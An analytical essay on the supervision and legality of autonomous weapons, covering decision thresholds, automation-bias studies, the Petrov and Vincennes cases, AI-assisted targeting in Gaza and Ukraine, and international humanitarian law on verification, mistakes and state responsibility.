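A 30-second wait that suits a loitering munition would be fatal for a ship. A sea-skimming missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches the ship 67 seconds after it appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away, and it would fly nine kilometres during the wait. Phalanx can usefully fire only over roughly the last two kilometres, which the missile covers in about seven seconds. Even the proposed five-second window for a human decision would use up most of that time, so the proposal exempts such defences.

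The difference also affects how much evidence each weapon needs. If the aim is to keep the expected harm as low as possible, the weapon should fire only when the chance that the target is genuine exceeds a threshold:

threshold = harm of a wrong shot ÷ (harm of a wrong shot + harm of wrongly holding fire)

If a missile would kill 100 people on a ship, and a wrong shot would at worst bring down a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold for firing is a probability of 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 per cent, that the target is a missile. A single detection that is right 28 per cent of the time would be ample. The threshold is much higher for a munition if attacking the wrong vehicle would kill four people, while letting one army truck go would lead to 0.2 deaths on average through what the truck does later. It is then 4 ÷ 4.2, or about 95 per cent, so even two agreeing sensors that together are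 right 88 per cent of the time would not be enough.

Commanders cannot estimate these numbers with any precision, and the law does not reduce the decision to a calculation like this. But the calculation does show that the ship's threshold is low because of what else the object could be, not because the ship's weapon is defensive. If the object might be an airliner carrying 176 people, like the one shot down over Tehran in 2020, the same ship's threshold rises from 2 to 64 per cent.

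Missile defences therefore need a different kind of fallback. Losing a data link alone should not stop a ship's gun from firing, because the gun's own radar can measure the speed, height and course of an incoming missile. The crew can restrict the gun in advance to fast, low-flying objects approaching the ship from a sector without friendly aircraft. If the radar is jammed and then recovers, the gun may have to fire again within a second. There will be no time to identify friendly aircraft, so the way to protect them has to be keeping them out of that sector.

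Air defences can also miss an attack. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. Radar had not detected the drone, according to a US Army review reported in the Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). At 9.38, about 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced "all clear", and the soldiers had taken off their helmets. The announcement may have been a fair summary of what the radar showed, but it could not rule out a drone that the radar was unable to detect.

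An automatic gun at such a port would combine the difficulties of both weapons. It would have to stop drones quickly among merchant ships and dock workers, and its rounds would land nearby. Drones leave more time than missiles. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and appears on radar five kilometres away takes 100 seconds to arrive, which is enough time to compare a radar track with a camera picture and ask an operator. If the radar first detects the drone at 500 metres, it arrives in ten seconds.

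## What human supervisors can catch in the time available

When radar detects a drone five kilometres away, about 100 seconds remain to consult an operator. How much this consultation helps depends on what the operator can see, what they know about the system, and what the weapon does if they don't answer.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief about the war in Ukraine, says a weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks only after a person approves, and a human on the loop if it attacks unless a person stops it. Only the on-the-loop weapon is autonomous in the sense used here.

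The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor runs out of time. Suppose a supervisor can examine only 60 of every 100 attacks the software proposes, and judges 90 per cent of those correctly. The table shows what happens to 100 lawful targets and 100 wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Lawful targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: no attack without approval | 54 | 6 |
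| On the loop: attack unless stopped | 94 | 46 |

Attacking only 54 of the targets is a disaster if they are missiles heading for a ship. If they are trucks on a public road, attacking 46 wrong ones is much worse than letting some army trucks go. But an in-the-loop operator gets the lower error rate only by withholding approval from the 40 proposals they have not examined. An operator who approves those 40 without reading them attacks 94 lawful targets and 46 wrong ones, the same as the on-the-loop supervisor.

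To judge a proposal at all, the supervisor has to see evidence such as the camera picture, and not only the software's label. They also need to know how the system tends to fail and which mode it is in, which the director in charge of the Patriot batteries near Karbala either did not know or had forgotten. And they need enough time for the whole sequence:

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + radio delay + time for the weapon to turn away

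Suppose these steps take 2, 5, 1, 1 and 2 seconds, a total of 11 seconds. A munition that starts its dive 500 metres away at 50 metres a second hits after 10 seconds, so the supervisor would be too late even if they made the right decision.

### Stanislav Petrov and the missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command at a bunker south of Moscow, had to judge whether a missile warning was genuine. The Soviet Union's new warning satellites had reported the launch of an American missile, and four more reports followed.

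The satellite had probably detected sunlight, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). It watched the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensor. That night the sun, the fields and the satellite were in line, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. The system reported successive launches as more clouds began to reflect the light.

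Petrov disbelieved the warning mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws, and Chatham House attributes his intuition partly to his experience of patchy Soviet warning systems. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch before reporting the alarm as false.

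RFE/RL and Physics Today add that ground radars showed nothing, but this can't have helped Petrov much when he made his decision. Forden and his co-authors put the warning time at up to 15 minutes for radars and perhaps 30 for satellites, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided in less than five, so the radars could only confirm his judgement afterwards.

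The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, disputes the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. On a warning alone, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a later launch order possible. RFE/RL, by contrast, writes that Petrov's superiors would have approved a counterstrike if he had passed the warning on. Podvig's version is more convincing because it explains how the command system worked, though he concedes that the evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react.

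The satellites were part of a warning system that could not fire anything, so the case is evidence about judging an alarm rather than supervising a weapon. It shows that a person can correctly reject a computer's conclusion using knowledge the computer lacks. However, Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed so few missiles. NORAD's display in 1979 showed more than 200, so the same reasoning would have made that false alarm look real.

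### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. They shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route, but crew members reported that it was descending. The American military inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. An operator had briefly picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After that, two key crew members were convinced they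 were tracking an F-14, and they fitted later information to that belief. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry found, more narrowly, that Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course correctly, but that people made the identification. The crew misread accurate data, which is not quite the same as rejecting a correct identification.

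Lack of time alone does not explain why Petrov was right and the Vincennes crew was wrong. The ship's captain had a little under four minutes from when he first learned of the possible threat, and Petrov took a little under five. Both Petrov and the crew compared the data with what they expected an attack to look like. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, but the warning system showed five. The crew expected an air attack in support of the gunboats, and an aircraft took off from a military airfield and flew towards them.

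If Petrov was wrong, the radars would show it some minutes later and his superiors could still respond. Waiting also seemed much more dangerous to the captain of the Vincennes, who believed that a fighter was about to attack his ship. People under threat may therefore be worst at questioning a warning when they have the strongest reason to act on it. These two cases can't show how often people get such decisions right, because they are famous for their outcomes, Petrov's success and the Vincennes crew's failure.

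### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, is easier to measure in an experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide.

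In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

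This pattern is harder to interpret because participants identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot do the task loses nothing by taking advice, so changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. The pattern is also weak evidence about trained operators, who can usually tell the aircraft apart.

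The 2026 study by Kahn and her colleagues tested people more like that operator. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the other group.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 per cent of the time. The AI was right in about half of these rounds. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group. The model adjusts for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something else about the cadets seems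 to matter, perhaps their military training, but the study can't show what.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is probably too high. The comparison group did 3,510 easier rounds (702 × 5). About 45 per cent of all its rounds had AI advice, which gives about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

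The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they did not. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust. An operator who relies on a test record has the same problem once a weapon is used outside the conditions of its tests. The Air Force's recogniser was confident but usually wrong in that situation.

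Several features of the experiment probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in combat. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a weapon's supervisor normally sees the software's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor who has seen a system make 500 correct identifications in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a threat when the system gives no warning, and its participants were not tired or under fire.

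Designers could ask supervisors for their own identification before showing them the software's, as in the experiment. This takes extra time, so it suits a loitering munition better than a ship's gun.

### Brief checks of AI-generated targets in Gaza

The best-known accounts of hurried review concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Lavender is a decision aid; people decided on the strikes, and separate weapons carried them out. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said in reports published by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call in April 2024 that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

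According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, the Israeli military acknowledged in its reply that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which helps human analysts and does not replace them. It called the magazines' figures "baseless in fact". It has also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

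Kahn and colleagues think the accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, better training for reviewers would have changed little, because they were applying a standard their commanders had set. Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle this without records of how long reviewers spent and how often they rejected a target.

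According to The Cove's article, an army needs a written procedure whether a review takes 20 seconds or 200, so the exact figures do not affect its main point. That is fair, but the figures matter a great deal for the people on the list. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were listed by mistake, compared with 37 people for an error rate of 1 per cent on a list of 3,700.

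A 20-second check could catch an obvious mismatch, such as a child in the picture. It could not establish whether a man belonged to an armed group, because that depends on intelligence others have gathered. An article in The Cove describes a scenario where analysts from an allied army have spent 16 hours studying a target and an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve the strike. The commander can't repeat the analysts' work but can ask a few questions about it. One question the article suggests is whether the target would still count as lawful without the AI's evidence.

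### Review under load in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment. It is also a decision aid, and Ukrainian officials say that people check the targets and decide what to attack. The Cipher Brief reports that it can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and its article asks when checking on that scale becomes a fiction. The workload depends on how long each check takes:

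12,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 67 hours a week

12,000 × 5 minutes = 1,000 hours a week

Two people could do the 20-second checks in an ordinary working week, while the five-minute checks would take 25 people. Ukraine may not have those people to spare, since many frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, according to the article. But analysts can concentrate on the targets that the army has ammunition to attack, which may be far fewer than the software finds.

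The Octopus interceptor drone was designed to find and destroy Russian attack drones in the air without a person approving each interception, so it is an autonomous weapon under human supervision. Full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine, according to the article, and most systems use software for navigation or for the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target.

The article gives no figures on how often Ukrainian analysts reject what Avengers proposes, so its concern about rubber-stamping is plausible but unproven. It usefully suggests treating approval rates close to 100 per cent as a warning sign. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers approve 995. Even if all five rejections were correct, reviewers would have approved 95 wrong targets.

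This calculation requires an estimate of how often the software is wrong. An army could directly measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding proposals that it knows to be wrong, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. These proposals would be simulated inputs in a live system, so the software would have to block the attack even if a reviewer approved it.

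### A legal minimum of five seconds

The five-second minimum in the previous section comes from an April 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The proposal would exempt time-critical defences and let commanders waive the rule if they notified Congress. The group wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who wants to remove it has to justify doing so.

The number comes from research on how quickly people understand a new situation. According to the group, people understand very little in less than about three seconds, and extra time helps until about seven. One of its two sources is a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. Participants watched short clips of traffic and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving after 20 seconds. Traffic is also familiar to most people, and drivers do not disguise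 their cars, so a supervisor viewing a thermal image of a battlefield may well need longer.

In five seconds, a supervisor can at most take a quick look at the picture, as in the earlier example of recognising an ambulance. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study had seven or ten seconds just to compare a few features of one aircraft with a guide.

The proposed five-second minimum also conflicts with the group's claim that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. The group argues that automatic and manual modes become indistinguishable at that speed. It answers that five seconds is a floor and not a guarantee of good judgement, and that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

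Its main historical example does not support the five-second figure either. The group says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, but the RAF's board of inquiry put the time at about one minute. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes. Both had much longer than five seconds but lacked or misread the information that mattered, so a five-second rule would not have changed either outcome.

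The law would also have to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. If the weapon then fires without an answer from the operator, it is still an on-the-loop weapon and the rule only delays it. If it holds fire until the operator answers, the operator is in the loop and the delay matters less, because an operator who needs 20 seconds can take them. The rule has a similar gap when one person supervises several weapons. If ten munitions each propose an attack at the same moment, the supervisor has five seconds to check all ten, or half a second for each.

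The Cipher Brief's article does not discuss the proposal, but it makes the main argument against a general rule of this kind, which is that requiring approval for each interception when many drones attack at once can cause more deaths than it prevents. The article recommends keeping human approval for slow decisions with high stakes and letting supervised weapons handle fast defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation also exempts fast defence, so the two positions differ more over offensive weapons, where the article favours a separate decision for each type of mission over one number for all.

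The waiver is a weaker point than the exemption because commanders would want it most when jamming cuts the link to the operator and nobody can catch a mistake. Notifying Congress might discourage routine waivers, but it would not protect the people near a particular strike.

### When a supervisor makes the result worse

Supervisors make mistakes too. Even with no time limit and nobody's life at stake, the West Point cadets got nearly a quarter of the practice aircraft wrong. A machine may do better on a narrow task in conditions its designers know well, such as measuring the speed and course of an incoming missile over open sea.

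Whether adding a person helps depends largely on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a supervisor stops 90 per cent of wrong attacks but also stops 10 per cent of correct ones. For every 100 attacks proposed by a ship's gun that is right 99 per cent of the time:

wrong attacks stopped = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

correct attacks stopped = 0.1 × 99 = 9.9

The supervisor would let about ten missiles through to prevent one mistaken shot. With the munition whose single sensor was right 28 per cent of the time, the same supervisor does far more good:

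wrong attacks stopped = 0.9 × 72 ≈ 65

correct attacks stopped = 0.1 × 28 ≈ 3

This does not justify full autonomy for every weapon that scores 99 per cent in tests. The score may not hold on the battlefield, and a single mistaken shot could hit an airliner. A supervisor who has no information beyond the machine's label and confidence score can't reliably tell a right proposal from a wrong one, and is unlikely to stop close to 90 per cent of the errors.

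The same reasoning suggests leaving simple calculations to software. The Vincennes crew had to compare altitude readings during a gunfight. A computer could have done this reliably and shown the word "climbing" next to the track on the main display. The captain would still have had to decide what the aircraft was, but he would have had direct evidence against the reports that it was descending.

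## The law on attacks made on false information

The captain of the Vincennes attacked an airliner he mistook for a fighter. Whether such an attack is unlawful depends mainly on what the attackers knew, what they could have found out in the time they had, and what they did about any doubts. The main rules are in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), a treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict.

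### The duties to verify, to treat doubt and to suspend

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bus taking soldiers to the front meets this definition but may stop meeting it on the way back.

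Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption only to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It therefore covers a bus, but does not directly cover an army truck that is now used as an ambulance.

The duty of verification does cover the truck. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Feasible means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. The wording was a compromise. According to Sari, one draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets, and Britain objected that nobody could meet an absolute duty. A commander who checks properly but is still wrong has therefore complied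 with this rule.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: collecting information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker assessed. Putting a target on an approved list does not permanently complete any of these tasks. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require commanders to keep reassessing a listed target until the attack.

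Article 57 also obliges attackers to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The word "apparent" implies that a person or system is still monitoring the situation during the attack. The ICRC concludes that designers should let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If users can't do this, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

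More information does not always remove doubt. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. The treaty therefore does not bind the home states of the makers of Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy.

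Much of Additional Protocol I also binds states that have not joined it, as customary law: rules that states follow because they consider them legally required. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duties to verify targets and to suspend attacks. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian whom the army accused of taking part in hostilities.

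Until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its law of war manual that customary international law requires people to be presumed civilian when their status is in doubt. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### How much doubt rules out an attack

No treaty gives a figure. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol would have attackers seek more information even if their doubt is slight, which many military lawyers reject because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari's survey of national manuals finds a wide range:

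| State | Standard |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | The attacker must be reasonably certain |
| United States | The attacker must honestly believe it in good faith, and not on speculation |

The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss think the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and on the harm that a wrong identification would do, so they consider a fixed threshold a mistake. Their view resembles the earlier calculation, in which a ship's gun could fire if there was a 2 per cent chance that the target was a missile, while a munition over a road needed 95 per cent certainty. Norway's standard, read literally, would forbid the ship to fire below 50 per cent. A sliding standard fits missile defence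 better, but it also makes it easier for a commander who wants to attack to argue that the target was worth the risk.

Someone has to turn the chosen standard into a number before the weapon is launched. "Reasonable certainty" might become a confidence score of 0.9, but the score has legal value only if it predicts how often the weapon is right. The experimental Air Force recogniser's scores did not predict this.

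### Honest and reasonable mistakes

The best-known case on mistaken military decisions is that of the German general Lothar Rendulic. In late 1944 his army retreated from Finland into northern Norway, destroyed houses across the region and forced out the inhabitants. At his trial in Nuremberg he said he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 the American judges acquitted him of the charges for the destruction because they assessed the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

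Historians now doubt that Rendulic made the mistake. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises research suggesting that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of Norway, proposed the larger plan for political reasons, and Hitler approved it. The prosecutors never asked Rendulic why he had not varied the destruction as the threat changed.

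Courts and armies still apply the rule drawn from the case, judging attackers on the information available when they acted, not on what came out later. But the attacker's belief must have been reasonable as well as honest. The Lieber Institute's article cites the international lawyer Yasmin Naqvi's statement of the test, under which a wrong assessment does not establish a violation of IHL if the commander acted reasonably on the information available. An attacker who makes a mistake because they failed to check that information does not meet the test.

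Criminal law is less settled. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element of the crime, such as intent. Article 32 does not mention whether the mistake must be reasonable. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes disputes about what kind of mistake should count, and cites the English case of Morgan, in which an honest mistake was enough to exclude guilt even if unreasonable. The Lieber Institute's article argues that the ICC should require reasonableness, so that commanders cannot escape liability by choosing not to know the facts.

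### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state

A state's responsibility is separate from any person's guilt. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles list circumstances that excuse a breach, including self-defence and force majeure, but not mistake.

On the "objectivist" view, a breach depends on what the state did, whatever its officials believed. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* cites the scholar Marko Milanovic for arguments in favour of this view. The toolkit finds only a few opinions that treat mistake as a separate excuse, and these often give little explanation.

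This does not settle the matter, because some obligations already contain a standard of reasonableness. The duty to verify plainly does, but it is less clear whether the ban on making civilians the object of attack does too. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, reads the ban leniently. According to the passage quoted in HSE University's *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (2020), an attack on civilians whom the attacker reasonably took for lawful targets is still an attack, but it is lawful if the attacker fully met the duty to verify.

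The best reason for this reading is that a stricter one would make the duty to verify nearly redundant. If a state broke the law every time its target turned out to be civilian, careful checking could reduce the number of violations but could never show that an attack had been lawful. Supporters of strict responsibility can answer that state responsibility is usually about who pays, and that a state that chose to use force can better bear the loss than a passenger's family. They can add that careful attackers would still escape criminal punishment.

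Governments sometimes avoid the question of legal responsibility by paying without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, and described the payment as ex gratia. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) treats the consequences of such mistakes for state responsibility as not yet fully worked out.

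### A bus hit because of a false position

Suppose a commander launches the loitering munition from the earlier examples against army trucks in a square ten kilometres on a side. Civilians have left the area, and soldiers have closed its roads. An enemy transmitter then shifts the munition's estimate of its position by three kilometres, so the square it stays within now includes an open public road. There it mistakes a bus for an army truck and kills the passengers.

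Two errors had to coincide. The munition's target profile also matches 2 per cent of vehicles that are not army trucks, and the commander made that tolerable by choosing a place without any. If 50 civilian vehicles use the open road during the hour, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The main question is whether the commander should have foreseen the spoofing. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon responds to spoofing before they launch it, just as they must know whether a satellite-guided bomb will work despite enemy interference. If nobody had reported spoofing in the area and the chance of it was one in 1,000, the risk of a false match on that road was about 0.06 per cent, and the launch looks reasonable. If another unit had reported spoofing that morning and the chance was one in three, the risk was about 21 per cent.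 The commander could then have kept the munition further from the road, waited, or used a weapon whose operator sees the target. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed.

An operator who watches the video, recognises a bus and has time to stop the dive must stop it. If the screen shows only a symbol inside the approved square, no mistake has become apparent, so the operator has probably broken no rule. Whoever left the video off the screen may still have failed to take a feasible precaution.

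Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, which seldom includes a weapon's developers, who may have finished their work years earlier. The passengers' families might sue the manufacturer over a defect, but in the United States the government contractor defence often protects a firm that built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers the firm knew about. That defence would not ordinarily protect a firm that hid a known weakness to spoofing. Hiding the weakness would also have made the commander's mistaken trust in the weapon more reasonable.

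Attributing an attack to the state is easy, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when an autonomous munition carries out the attack. Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that a state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises deployment. If the launch was careless, the state has breached its duty to take precautions. If everyone acted reasonably, the state is responsible only on the strict reading of the ban on attacking civilians.

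### Whose belief counts

The test of honest and reasonable mistake depends on someone having held a belief about the target. The munition produced a score, but nobody believed that this bus was an army truck, so a court has no belief to examine for honesty.

The commander did have a general belief, roughly that anything the munition attacked in that hour would be an enemy army truck inside the square. A court can examine this belief in the ordinary way, by asking what the test reports showed about buses and whether anyone had warned of spoofing. Relying on this belief is the most workable answer for criminal law because it concerns a real person's state of mind. However, a general belief can be reasonable and still be wrong about some vehicles, as the commander knew when accepting a weapon with a 2 per cent error rate.

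A court could instead treat the weapon's output as if it were a belief and ask whether there were good enough grounds for it. Sari comes close to this by treating the threshold for attack as a question of whether the system and its programming are adequate. Pacholska takes a similar approach to machine-learning weapons that change their own rules of operation. If states ever field them, she suggests treating the weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs. That would help a claim against the state, but it would not identify a person whom a criminal court could try.

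It makes sense to judge the state on everything its forces knew. Suppose an electronic-warfare unit recorded the false signals an hour before launch, but its report never reached the commander. The commander's belief may still be reasonable, but the state had the information and failed to pass it on. Something similar apparently happened before the strike on the Minab school, when an analyst's note about the site was not in the main targeting database.

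### Whether the checks can all happen before launch

Lawyers disagree about when, and by whom, the legal assessment of an autonomous attack has to be made.

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful before they activate the weapon, because it acts alone afterwards. It treats each later engagement as an attack that began at activation, much as the law on mines imposes duties on those who lay them at the time of laying. The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

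That is possible only within tight limits on time, area and type of target. In August the ICRC (2026) again called for a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, and ban those aimed at people. The strength of this position is that an identifiable person remains answerable for each strike. It also works well for an anti-radar munition used where only the enemy operates the type of radar it targets, since almost anything the munition can hit will be a lawful target.

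Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular object about to be hit. At activation the user has only a category of target, so nobody can yet confirm that a particular vehicle belongs to it. International judges rejected similar reasoning in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. The appeals chamber would not accept the character of a zone as proof that attacks within it were lawful, and insisted on looking at who the targets of particular incidents were. If only people may verify targets, and they cannot finish doing so before launch, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

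Its defenders can reply that the limits make the missing check unimportant, because everything that matches the target profile in a well-chosen area will be a lawful target. That is true only while the limits hold, and in the case of the bus they did not. The closed square was the main protection for civilians, and the false signal moved it without the commander's knowledge.

If verification continues after launch, a person or a machine has to do it. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law requires discretion during an attack, that automated systems cannot exercise it, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. The duty to suspend an attack supports their argument, since an attacker has to notice that circumstances have changed before reacting. But their argument also seems to make Phalanx unlawful, the automated gun that navies have used for decades against missiles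 that leave no time for discretion.

Sari accepts that the duty continues but would let a machine perform it. Article 57 does not require a person to carry out each task, and a weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence applies a version of the presumption about doubt. But he adds that if a person can feasibly verify targets better than the machine, the attacker must use the person, other things being equal. Delegation is acceptable only if the machine meets the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

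The presumption protects civilians only if the attacker, human or machine, can register uncertainty. A weapon whose recogniser gives a combine harvester a 97.6 per cent probability of being a tank will not hold fire, although a person looking at the same picture would. Sari's approach is convincing for radar signatures, but for vehicles on a public road it requires a reliability that no public test has yet shown.

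Proportionality is harder still, because the likely harm to civilians depends on where the target is and who is beside it. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its pictures to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgement itself, but he thinks current systems are not capable of this. Or it could break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which simpler software could do but which would rule out many attacks. Only the first could have saved the bus, and only if the person had recognised it in the picture. The other two would probably have failed, because the munition had classified the bus as the target.

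The positions also lead to different inquiries after an attack. Under the ICRC's approach, investigators would focus on whether the commander should have foreseen the spoofing. Under Sari's, they would also ask whether the munition made every feasible check in flight, such as comparing its satellite position with its inertial sensor's reading, so the state would have a reason to fit that sensor.

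### Ruses, perfidy and the sender of the false signal

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses, and its examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers are ruses. A false satellite signal is usually a ruse too, because it gives a weapon false information about its own location, not about whether the law protects anyone.

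The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to surrender and then shoot those who come to take them prisoner. Broadcasting an airliner's identity from a fighter aircraft to get close enough to kill would very probably be perfidy too.

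Some deceptions fall outside perfidy but are still unlawful. If an army paints a red cross on an ammunition truck only to get it past a munition, the trick kills nobody, but Article 38 still forbids misusing the emblem. Disguising the truck as an ordinary civilian one probably breaks neither Article 38 nor the article on perfidy, but it gives the other side a reason to distrust real civilian trucks.

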